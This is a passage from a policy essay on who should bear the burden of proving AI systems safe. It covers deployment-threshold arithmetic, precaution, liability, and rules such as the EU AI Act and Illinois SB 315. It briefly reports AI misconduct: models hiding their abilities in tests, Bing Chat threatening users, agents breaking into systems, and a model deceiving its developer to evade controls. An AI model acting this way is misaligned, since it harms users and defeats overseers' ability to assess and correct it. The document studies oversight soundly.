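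Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. But these practitioners may share the bias Leveson warns about. The DeepMind review is also inconclusive, because the reviewers noticed many of the problems on first reading, and faults might be harder to find in a more polished case. Researchers could test this by planting errors in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find, as AISI did with models that hid their abilities.

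## Who should bear the burden of proof

Even a well-reviewed safety case leaves some doubt. Somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and who loses if the developer cannot reduce it further. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) addresses the first question. A drug company should be very sure that a medicine does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but a manufacturer can accept a batch of belt buckles on weaker evidence. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves that question.

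The 95% confidence level in the rule of three is a choice of this kind. A regulator who wanted 99% confidence that the triage adviser makes at most one fatal error in 100,000 uses would need about 460,000 cases without a fatal error, rather than 300,000.

Some philosophers object that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave others to act on it. Rudner replied that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, that the probability is correct. This may not convince everyone, since a tester could report a range and say how firm it is. But for AI systems, moral choices arise long before anyone reports a probability. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, draws on work by Koray Karaca to explain that a developer can train a model to treat all errors alike or to avoid some more than others. If the triage adviser's developer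 weights all errors equally, it has already treated a missed heart attack as no worse than an unnecessary appointment.

### The deployment threshold

A short calculation makes Rudner's point more precise. Let p be the probability that a system is unsafe, B the benefit of deploying it if it is safe, and H the harm of deploying it if it is unsafe. Both B and H are relative to carrying on with current practice. The expected gain from deploying is:

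(1 − p) × B − p × H

Deploying a system has positive expected value when the probability that it is unsafe, p, is below the deployment threshold of B ÷ (B + H), where B is the benefit if it is safe and H is the harm if it is not. If a triage adviser would save 10 lives a year if safe and cause 990 deaths a year if unsafe, the threshold is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so B = 1 and H = 99 give the same result. For a film recommender that could do about as much harm as good, the threshold would be about 50%.

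*Affirmative safety* gives illustrative limits that regulators might set for each type of risk, from 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. By the formula, a limit of 1 in 100,000 is right if the harm would be 99,999 times the benefit. The proposal does not specify whether the limits apply per model or per year. If they apply per year, ten developers who each stay exactly at the 1 in 100,000 limit for 50 years would together create a risk of about 0.5%.

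### When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold

Who has the burden of proof can decide whether an adviser is deployed, though it would hardly matter if everyone agreed on p, B and H. Suppose the evidence only narrows the adviser's p to between 0.1% and 10%. If the developer must show that p is below 1%, the developer will fail and the adviser will stay off the market. If a critic must show that p is above 1%, the critic will fail and people will use the adviser. If the evidence had narrowed p to between 0.01% and 0.5%, the adviser would have passed under both rules.

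A regulator could try to avoid the problem by averaging the two figures, but the decision would then depend on who chooses the weights. If 0.1% and 10% seem equally likely, the average is about 5%, and the adviser fails. If the regulator is 95% sure of the lower figure, the average is about 0.6%, and the adviser passes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can choose such weights reliably for the largest risks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents and poker players can calculate them from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable records or rules. These forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The risks of a triage adviser are easier to estimate because a pilot can narrow the range.

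Inductive risk does not by itself determine who should supply the missing evidence. *Inductive Risk* quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's advice that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". Despite the wording, her advice is about the standard of proof, which is how much evidence is enough. A regulator could accept a threshold of 1% and still have to decide whether the developer or its critics must supply the evidence.

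### Reasons to put the burden on developers

Akash Wasil, who also worked on *Affirmative safety*, had heard people suggest that companies should be free to deploy a model if outside evaluators could find nothing wrong with it. In *Shifting the burden of proof*, he calls this a dangerous precedent. Evaluators may miss many kinds of danger, particularly if a model hides them, and the developer would benefit from every weakness in the tests. Wasil also argues that developers have more money, expertise and access than outside evaluators. Developers can therefore usually get the evidence more easily. The developer of the triage adviser, for example, already has the model, training records and logs, whereas an outsider has to negotiate for each of them.

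Developers also create the risk and profit from it, but other people suffer most of the harm. Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI companies are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. If the benefit is B = 1 and the harm is H = 99, the right deployment threshold for society is a 1% chance of being unsafe. A company that captured the whole benefit but paid for only a tenth of the harm would calculate its own threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, and could honestly conclude that a system with a 5% chance of being unsafe was worth releasing.

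Developers' arguments are sometimes lopsided too. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), many have argued that the benefits of AI agents make even large risks small by comparison, while their lawyers will argue that nobody could have predicted the harm. A company that claims to know the benefit (B) but not the probability (p) or size (H) of the harm has not shown that its system is below the threshold.

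If developers do not bear the burden of proof, it may fall on the people their systems harm. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) describes the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The paper argues that AI deployments often invert the burden of proof, because people have to show that a system harmed them while its vendor rarely has to show that it works. Silk adds that the victims must argue against the developer's evidence of success without knowing much about the system. The people Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused of fraud were in this position. *The Evidence Ladder* is a preprint that relies on a few well-known cases, which show how serious the problem can be but not how common it is.

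### Evidence for regulation

The burden of proof also arises when a government considers regulation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but warn that demanding too much of it before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it.

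One reason to put the burden of proof on companies is that they control much of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If regulators have to prove danger before they can require any records, a company can lower its risk of being regulated by not looking for danger.

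A good record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the formula behind the rule of three, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

Casper and colleagues compare today's demands for evidence with those of the tobacco industry's defenders, one of whom, a cancer doctor, told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is only partly fair, because researchers already had strong evidence in 1965 that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas some of the AI harms under discussion have never happened. Casper and colleagues also caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as part of one camp.

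More usefully, they separate rules about what developers may do (substantive regulation) from rules about how developers work (process regulation). A ban on AI triage would be substantive, while a duty to register the adviser, assess its risks and report incidents would be process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they consider it a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner. In legal terms, these duties require the developer to produce evidence, but not to persuade anyone before deployment.

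Some developers fear that this evidence will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would be evidence-based policy working as intended, because the evidence would have persuaded policymakers to act. They also say the paperwork is a small burden. That seems right for the largest companies, which have already publicly committed to much of it, but less obviously so for small ones.

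### Delay, impossible proofs and small companies

Placing the burden on developers can lead to deaths while they gather evidence, as *The Enemy of Good* argued about driverless cars. But waiting may do less harm than deploying at once. Suppose the triage adviser has a 5% chance of being unsafe and would be useful for ten years. If it is safe, it saves 10 lives a year. If it is unsafe, it loses 990 lives in the first year, and the developer then withdraws it. Suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether it is safe.

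| Choice | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 990 = 45.5 |
| Test for a year, then deploy if safe | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 |
| Never deploy | 0 |

Deploying now is better than never deploying, but testing first is better than both. An average of 9.5 lives (0.95 × 10) are lost for each year of testing, so testing first is better than deploying now as long as it takes no more than about five years. If the tests would take eight years, or would probably never settle the question, the developer would have a strong case for deploying now. A rule that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore needs tests that developers can finish in a reasonable time.

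Such tests may not exist. A developer cannot prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm, so a rule that literally required this proof would ban these models. Wasil wants evidence that models are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but acknowledges that researchers do not yet have concrete answers about what would count. *Affirmative safety* suggests using evidence from a model's internal workings, but reported in 2024 that research on them had not produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen the case for a model's safety. Statistics cannot supply the missing evidence for the rarest disasters either. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 per model would require releasing 300,000 comparable models without a disaster.

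A regulator can answer part of this objection by lowering the standard of proof while leaving the burden on the developer. The triage developer might have to show good results from an audit and a pilot instead of proving that no patient will die. For dangers such as AI-enabled biological weapons, though, lowering the standard means accepting a risk that nobody can measure. Wasil would accept the delay because he thinks the possible permanent disempowerment or destruction of humanity far outweighs the benefit of having safe AI a few years sooner.

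Large companies can also meet the burden of proof more easily than small ones. Even the cheapest outside audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs about $300,000. *The Evidence Ladder* suggests that small developers share templates and test sets, which would help with routine tests but not with a pilot in their own customers' hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits on who may build or release powerful models, such as licensing, reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same model, so an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them.

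They also object that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every way people will use it. This is a reason to divide the burden, as the component safety cases that Barrett and colleagues recommend would do. The model's supplier could be required to show how it behaves under stated conditions, and the triage developer to show that those conditions hold for its patients.

### The precautionary principle

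People who want developers to prove safety often rely on some form of the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, summarises the principle as advice to avoid steps that create a risk of harm and to be cautious until safety is established. *Paralyzing Principle*, a Cato Institute article, explains that the weak version of the principle applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version has no such limit and reverses the burden of proof.

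The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version because it gives no direction. Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. In triage, for example, nurses also misjudge urgency. If nobody may take a risk without proof of safety, a hospital may not introduce the AI adviser, but it may not keep relying on its nurses either.

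In practice, a regulator avoids this paralysis by demanding proof only for new systems. Sunstein's objection then is that the regulator must justify treating new and old risks differently. In triage, the regulator has some good reasons to do so. Researchers have measured the nurses' error rate, while the AI adviser's error rate in real use is unknown. A flaw in the adviser would also affect far more patients than one nurse's mistakes. These reasons are weaker where current practice is very bad or nobody has measured it. An adviser for a remote region without clinicians might reasonably face a lighter burden of proof than one for a city with good hospitals.

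In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein's preferred alternative is to balance costs against benefits. The deployment threshold does this, and it avoids paralysis by counting the harm of current practice in B. But a regulator who cannot estimate p cannot complete the calculation and still needs a rule for deciding.

### Resilience instead of prior proof

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They prefer resilience to precaution because it does not require predicting which harms will occur. For the triage adviser, resilience might mean prompt reporting of deaths, a way to switch the adviser off within minutes, and enough nurses on duty to take over.

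Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) uses the history of cybersecurity as an example. Programs that spread through the early internet caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. The defence that eventually worked was to pay people for reporting weaknesses, improve browsers and operating systems, and repair faults faster. Governments did not have to restrict access to computers. The essay accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but wants a stronger justification for a rule if it:

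- restricts people because of harm that has not happened
- falls on companies that are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal democratic process

Kapoor and Narayanan focus mainly on people who misuse AI. Their point about responsibility is weaker when a developer's own systems do the damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having misused them. Resilience also helps less if the harm is very large or happens faster than anyone can respond. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition to AI-assisted cyberattacks will not be smooth by default, and that governments have been slow to invest in resilience.

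A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws about the harm AI is doing now. The argument therefore gives a hospital little reason to buy a triage adviser without evidence. Like Casper and colleagues, they support incident reporting, transparency from developers and protection for whistleblowers. They disagree with supporters of a developer's burden mainly over whether a company should have to persuade somebody before it releases a model.

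### A burden that grows with the stakes

One compromise is to require more evidence when an error would be more serious or harder to reverse. *The Evidence Ladder* sets this out in a table, simplified here.

| Stakes | Examples | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low and reversible | Product recommendations | Developer's own tests |
| Medium and reversible | Customer service, study aids | Tests on held-out or past cases, or an independent audit |
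| High and partly reversible | Hiring screens, clinic triage that staff can override | Independent audit and a monitored pilot |
| High and hard to reverse | Welfare eligibility, grading, credit limits | Monitored pilot, then certification and continuing review |

The deployment threshold supports requiring stronger evidence when the harm is more serious, since a larger H lowers the acceptable p. Reversibility also matters, because a developer who learns of a bad film recommendation can correct it and stop the harm from growing, but no one can undo a death or the release of a model that anyone can download.

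It is hard to decide where a system belongs in the table. Clinic triage is placed below credit limits because staff can override it. An adviser that speaks directly to patients has no staff to override it and seems to belong in the last row, but its developer has a reason to describe it as information that people are free to ignore. The field a system is used in is also a poor guide to where it belongs. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI in insurance might make an important decision or just read a scanned form. A regulator should therefore classify each use separately.

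Developers could also have to meet the burden of proof more than once. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines a US government project to build AI that matches people across all cognitive areas. She proposes checkpoints where the project would have to present an affirmative safety case before starting the next stage of development. These checkpoints would cover dangers that arise before release, which a single deployment decision would miss.

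### A burden that shifts after initial evidence

A regulator could instead let developers deploy without proof and require it only after someone produces credible evidence of danger. Self-defence in a murder trial works in much the same way.

When the stakes are high, fairly weak evidence can be enough to justify the shift. Suppose the triage adviser's chance of being unsafe is 0.5%, below its threshold of 1%. A researcher then reports several failures of a kind that would be five times as likely if the adviser were unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is unsafe is now:

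(0.005 × 5) ÷ (0.005 × 5 + 0.995 × 1) = 0.025

The adviser is still 97.5% likely to be safe, so the researcher has not proved that it is dangerous. But a 2.5% chance of danger is above the threshold, so the developer should have to produce more evidence or withdraw the adviser.

Some developers have applied a similar rule to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that OpenAI activated extra safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they had reached its "High" capability level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show a dangerous level of ability. In both cases, uncertainty about a model's abilities was enough to require safeguards but nothing more, and the companies judged for themselves whether those safeguards were sufficient.

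A shifting burden works only if someone is looking for the initial evidence. People who did not know MIDAS had accused them could not have supplied it. The threshold for shifting the burden also needs to be high enough that a competitor cannot get a good system taken off the market by inventing a few failures. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a way to manage this in her imagined project, where staff would have to report a worrying ability well before it reached the level at which work must stop. A triage regulator could likewise investigate after a few reported failures and suspend the adviser only if it confirmed them.

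### Liability after harm

Under a liability system, a developer can deploy without anyone's approval but may have to pay for the harm it causes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that AI developers, as professionals, owe a duty of care to their customers and perhaps to members of the public who use their products. *Operational Agency* (2026) would judge them by the standard of a "reasonable AI developer", meaning a prudent expert. It draws on tugboat law, under which operators acquired a duty to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, even if other operators did not. Similarly, a developer with safety logs would have a duty to act on them.

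The prospect of paying damages should encourage developers to test their systems without a regulator having to specify how. But victims normally have to prove negligence, which puts the burden back on them. A patient's family would have to show that the triage adviser gave negligent advice and that better advice would have saved the patient. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which would help if the developer had to keep such records. A developer might also argue that a user who got round its safeguards was responsible for the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only when the user's attack was sophisticated, so that developers could not benefit from weak safeguards.

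Liability also gives companies too little incentive to prevent harm they could never pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would gain from releasing the model if it expected a profit of more than $10 million. Compulsory insurance could make more money available, but insurers would have the same trouble estimating the risk as everyone else.

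### Roles closed whatever the evidence

Some people would refuse to use AI in a few roles, such as deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, however well it performed in tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives a general reason for caution about the most severe harms, which is that nobody can wait for them to happen before deciding how to prevent them. The paper lists "avoiding deployment in situations with extreme stakes" among the ways to reduce harm from AI mistakes, but it does not name particular roles.

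One argument for barring AI from the launch role is that no obtainable evidence would be good enough. To show that a system would mistake fewer than one in a million false alarms for an attack, its developer would need to test it on about 3 million realistic false alarms without a mistake. Only a handful of serious false alarms have ever occurred. The developer could simulate the rest, but would have to guess what the next real one would look like. Under this argument, a new method of proof could one day justify using AI.

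Another argument is that a decision to kill millions of people should belong to someone who is answerable for it. Better evidence of an AI system's reliability would not address this objection. Sunstein's point about inaction applies to both arguments. If people are more likely than an AI system to mistake a false alarm for an attack, leaving the decision to people also has risks. A government might respond by allowing an AI system to raise doubts about a launch but never to recommend one, although this could delay the response to a real attack.

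A role can also be closed to AI by default but opened later. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the US government should need approval from Congress before it deploys AI in certain high-risk roles. The executive branch would have to persuade Congress, and the role would stay closed if Congress did nothing.

If AI were banned from making decisions, it might still have great influence over them. An officer with ten minutes to interpret a warning may have no way to check an AI system's assessment and may just follow it. A government that wanted to keep humans in control of the decision would therefore have to restrict such advice as well, or give the officer another source of information and enough time to use it.

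## What laws and developers' own rules require

Under a 1938 American law, a drug company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer kept asking for more data. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company must wait for the FDA's approval and supply "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug works.

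An inconclusive trial therefore keeps a drug off the market, which makes drug approval the standard example of a developer bearing the burden of proof. Yet even drug approval relies heavily on averages. A typical trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or a comparison treatment and compares how the two groups do, so it can easily miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a fatal side effect, the true rate could still be one death in every 1,000 patients, by the rule of three. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval.

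### AI medical devices

The FDA requires less evidence for most medical devices that use AI. Their makers usually take a route called 510(k), in which they show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For a program that reads scans, the evidence is often a test on stored images, with experts' readings as the right answers. This resembles the held-out test behind the triage adviser's 0.5% error rate, although the maker normally reports missed disease and false alarms separately. The maker seldom has to show in a trial that patients do better. After a chain of such comparisons, the newest program may differ a good deal from the first product.

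The FDA has a stricter review process for the riskiest devices. It can also approve a plan for future changes, which lets the maker update its software within agreed limits without applying again. The plan must describe how the maker will test each update, which partly addresses the worry that evidence about one version is of little use for judging the next.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software for patients, such as the public triage adviser. But whether a product counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for, so the developer has a reason to call the adviser a source of general information.

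### Who must show what

Few of the rules for AI resemble drug approval. The table compares the main ones.

| Regime | Who must show it, and to whom | What they must show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Company, to the FDA | Safety, and substantial evidence that the drug works | Before sale |
| US AI devices, usual route | Maker, to the FDA | Equivalence to a product already on sale | Before sale |
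| UN driving rules | Manufacturer, to an approval authority where national law requires approval | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Before sale, then monitoring |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Provider, mostly to itself, sometimes to an outside body | Managed risks and "appropriate" accuracy | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Developer, to the European Commission | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | Before and after release, but no prior approval |
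| EU product liability | Injured person, to a court; the company if the court presumes a defect | A defect that caused the harm | After harm |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developer, to an independent auditor | Substantial compliance with the Act | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Large developer, to the public and the state | A published safety framework; reports of serious incidents | Before and after release |
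| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer, to a verification body | Compliance with standards for assessing AI | Voluntary, from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies, to an outside auditor | Internal controls | Voluntary, since September 2026 |
| Developers' own policies | Developer, mostly to itself | That a danger is absent, or that safeguards are in place | Before release, sometimes earlier |

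### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

The UN rules on automated driving come closest to requiring the kind of argument that writers on AI safety recommend. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that approval depends on a safety case, and that no single test method is enough, so the manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and real-road driving. The manufacturer must also have its safety management audited, record safety-relevant data in the vehicle and report incidents after launch.

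The safety case covers only stated operating conditions, including the type of road, the weather and the light. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets general requirements, for example that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no numerical limits. A limit on deaths would have been hard to enforce, since Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing parity with human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. Without numerical limits, though, much depends on the official who reads the safety case.

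The "competent and careful" driver standard, which resembles the British one, also leaves room for judgement. A draft amendment to the accompanying guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, without favouring any approach. One company might compare its system with a simulated driver and another with real drivers' insurance claims, and both could be acceptable.

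Countries adopted the same rules for self-driving cars under two agreements. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a vehicle made in one member country of the older agreement can be sold in the others without further checks, so a car that one lenient authority wrongly approves could be sold in all of them. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals. An official of the forum expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

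Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and Sidley considers it almost certain that US regulations will not copy the UN text. A safety case that an official in Europe must accept before the car can be sold may therefore not need anyone's approval in the United States.

### Three kinds of duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates some systems based on their use and others based on their capabilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with hiring. A system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of its use, while the general-purpose model underneath it may pose a systemic risk however it is used. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

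Emergency patient triage is on the list of high-risk uses. The provider of a triage system must manage its risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. For most listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance, although many medical devices also need approval from an outside body. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

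The duties for general-purpose models took effect first, in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have to produce evidence, but they do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so it is up to the Commission to find any problem with the evidence.

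Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in 2025. For models with systemic risk, the Code calls for a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification, which amounts to a short safety case. It also calls for evaluation by qualified outsiders. A developer may skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable because such testers are scarce, but a developer may also fail to find any because it offers them poor access or little time.

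The third kind of duty arises after someone gets hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. However, a court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to hand over
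- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the triage adviser tells a man with severe asthma to wait until morning, and he dies. If his family has a plausible claim and the developer will not produce the adviser's records, the court presumes that the adviser was defective. This considerably helps the family, who could hardly have examined the model themselves, and gives the developer a reason to keep good records.

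Postponing the high-risk duties weakens the second presumption for now, because a family cannot rely on the breach of a duty that does not yet apply. Other product rules, such as those for medical devices, may fill part of the gap. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data but not purely financial loss, so it would do little for people like those falsely accused of fraud through MIDAS. Kierans and colleagues note that the Commission abandoned its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in early 2025.

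### Audits in Illinois

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require an annual independent audit. The audit requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train.

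The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment cannot depend on the result. The developer still hires the auditor, so the auditor can still hope for another contract.

A clean audit would show that the developer had substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, but not that the model was safe. If a framework promises a weak test for biological dangers and the developer runs that test, the auditor has no deviation to report. A vague promise is even harder to break. The law could therefore encourage developers to promise less, although it requires every framework to cover certain subjects, such as the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer must also publish any material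 change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so outsiders could see if it weakened its commitments.

The Act covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. Like the definitions of a hazard that Feakins and colleagues criticise, this one leaves out a triage adviser whose errors kill patients one at a time. It also doesn't include bad medical advice among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

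Reporting rules have similar limits. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in 29 days after documenting it. The Illinois deadline would probably not have applied to a similar event, because most of the Act's definitions of an incident require injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Large developers will still have to send the state regular confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

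Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a 3% EU fine would be $600 million, 200 times the higher Illinois penalty. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue under it.

### Voluntary checks and federal opposition

California made verification voluntary. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says that SB 813 creates independent organisations to assess AI systems, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

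A June draft of SB 813 had two kinds of standard, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Meeting the minimum standard would show that a system complied with state law, and meeting the advanced standard would show that it substantially exceeded the minimum. The legislature changed the bill before the governor signed it, so the final standards may differ. A careful developer could use a good assessment to win customers, but a careless one can skip the assessment and leave buyers to decide how suspicious to be of an unverified product.

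The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so no court can enforce it directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can still have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable and may look to such standards to decide. If they are right, a plaintiff might use the accord after an accident against a company that signed it and then ignored its auditor.

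The state laws may not last in their present form. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, notes that a December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws that obstruct innovation. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Akerman reports that the state repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, after political pressure and a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government joined. Illinois prepared for a federal law by agreeing to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules include independent audits.

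### Safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out

Developers' own policies put the burden of proof on the developer when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both define levels of dangerous capability and tie stronger safeguards to them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI applied them to ChatGPT agent. Neither company waited for proof that its model had reached the relevant level, because it could not rule that out.

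In a later case, Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release that gave only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, its staff would have spent those weeks using a Critical-level model under the weaker controls.

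A calculation like the one for the deployment threshold shows why such a rule can make sense. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit, mainly because they block some legitimate researchers, and that leaving a dangerous model without them costs 99. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance of danger is above 1%. Suppose an assessor starts at 10%, and the developer's tests would detect the danger 80% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance of danger is still:

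(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.022

At 2.2%, the developer should still add the safeguards, even though its tests found no danger at all.

The rule's weakness is that a developer can never rule out a danger completely, so it has to decide how small a chance to ignore. In the December 2025 ratings by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that chooses the tests and decides what "rule out" means has a good deal of control over when the rule applies.

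The rule also requires only safeguards. A company could apply every safeguard in its policy to a model that was still too dangerous to release, so people also ask what would make the company stop.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may end up with the most capable models. But the change makes the promise depend on what other companies do. If two rivals are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become.

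Stelling and colleagues had warned about this before the change. They noted that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across companies. They also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and often left it unclear who made the final decision.

Anthropic received the highest overall score in those ratings, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The ratings predate the February rewrite, so they do not describe Anthropic's current policy. The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following a proposal that one of them had led. A company with a different idea of good risk management could therefore fairly dispute some of the scores. The comparison with other AI companies would be harder to dispute. A company that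 adopted the best existing practice among them on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

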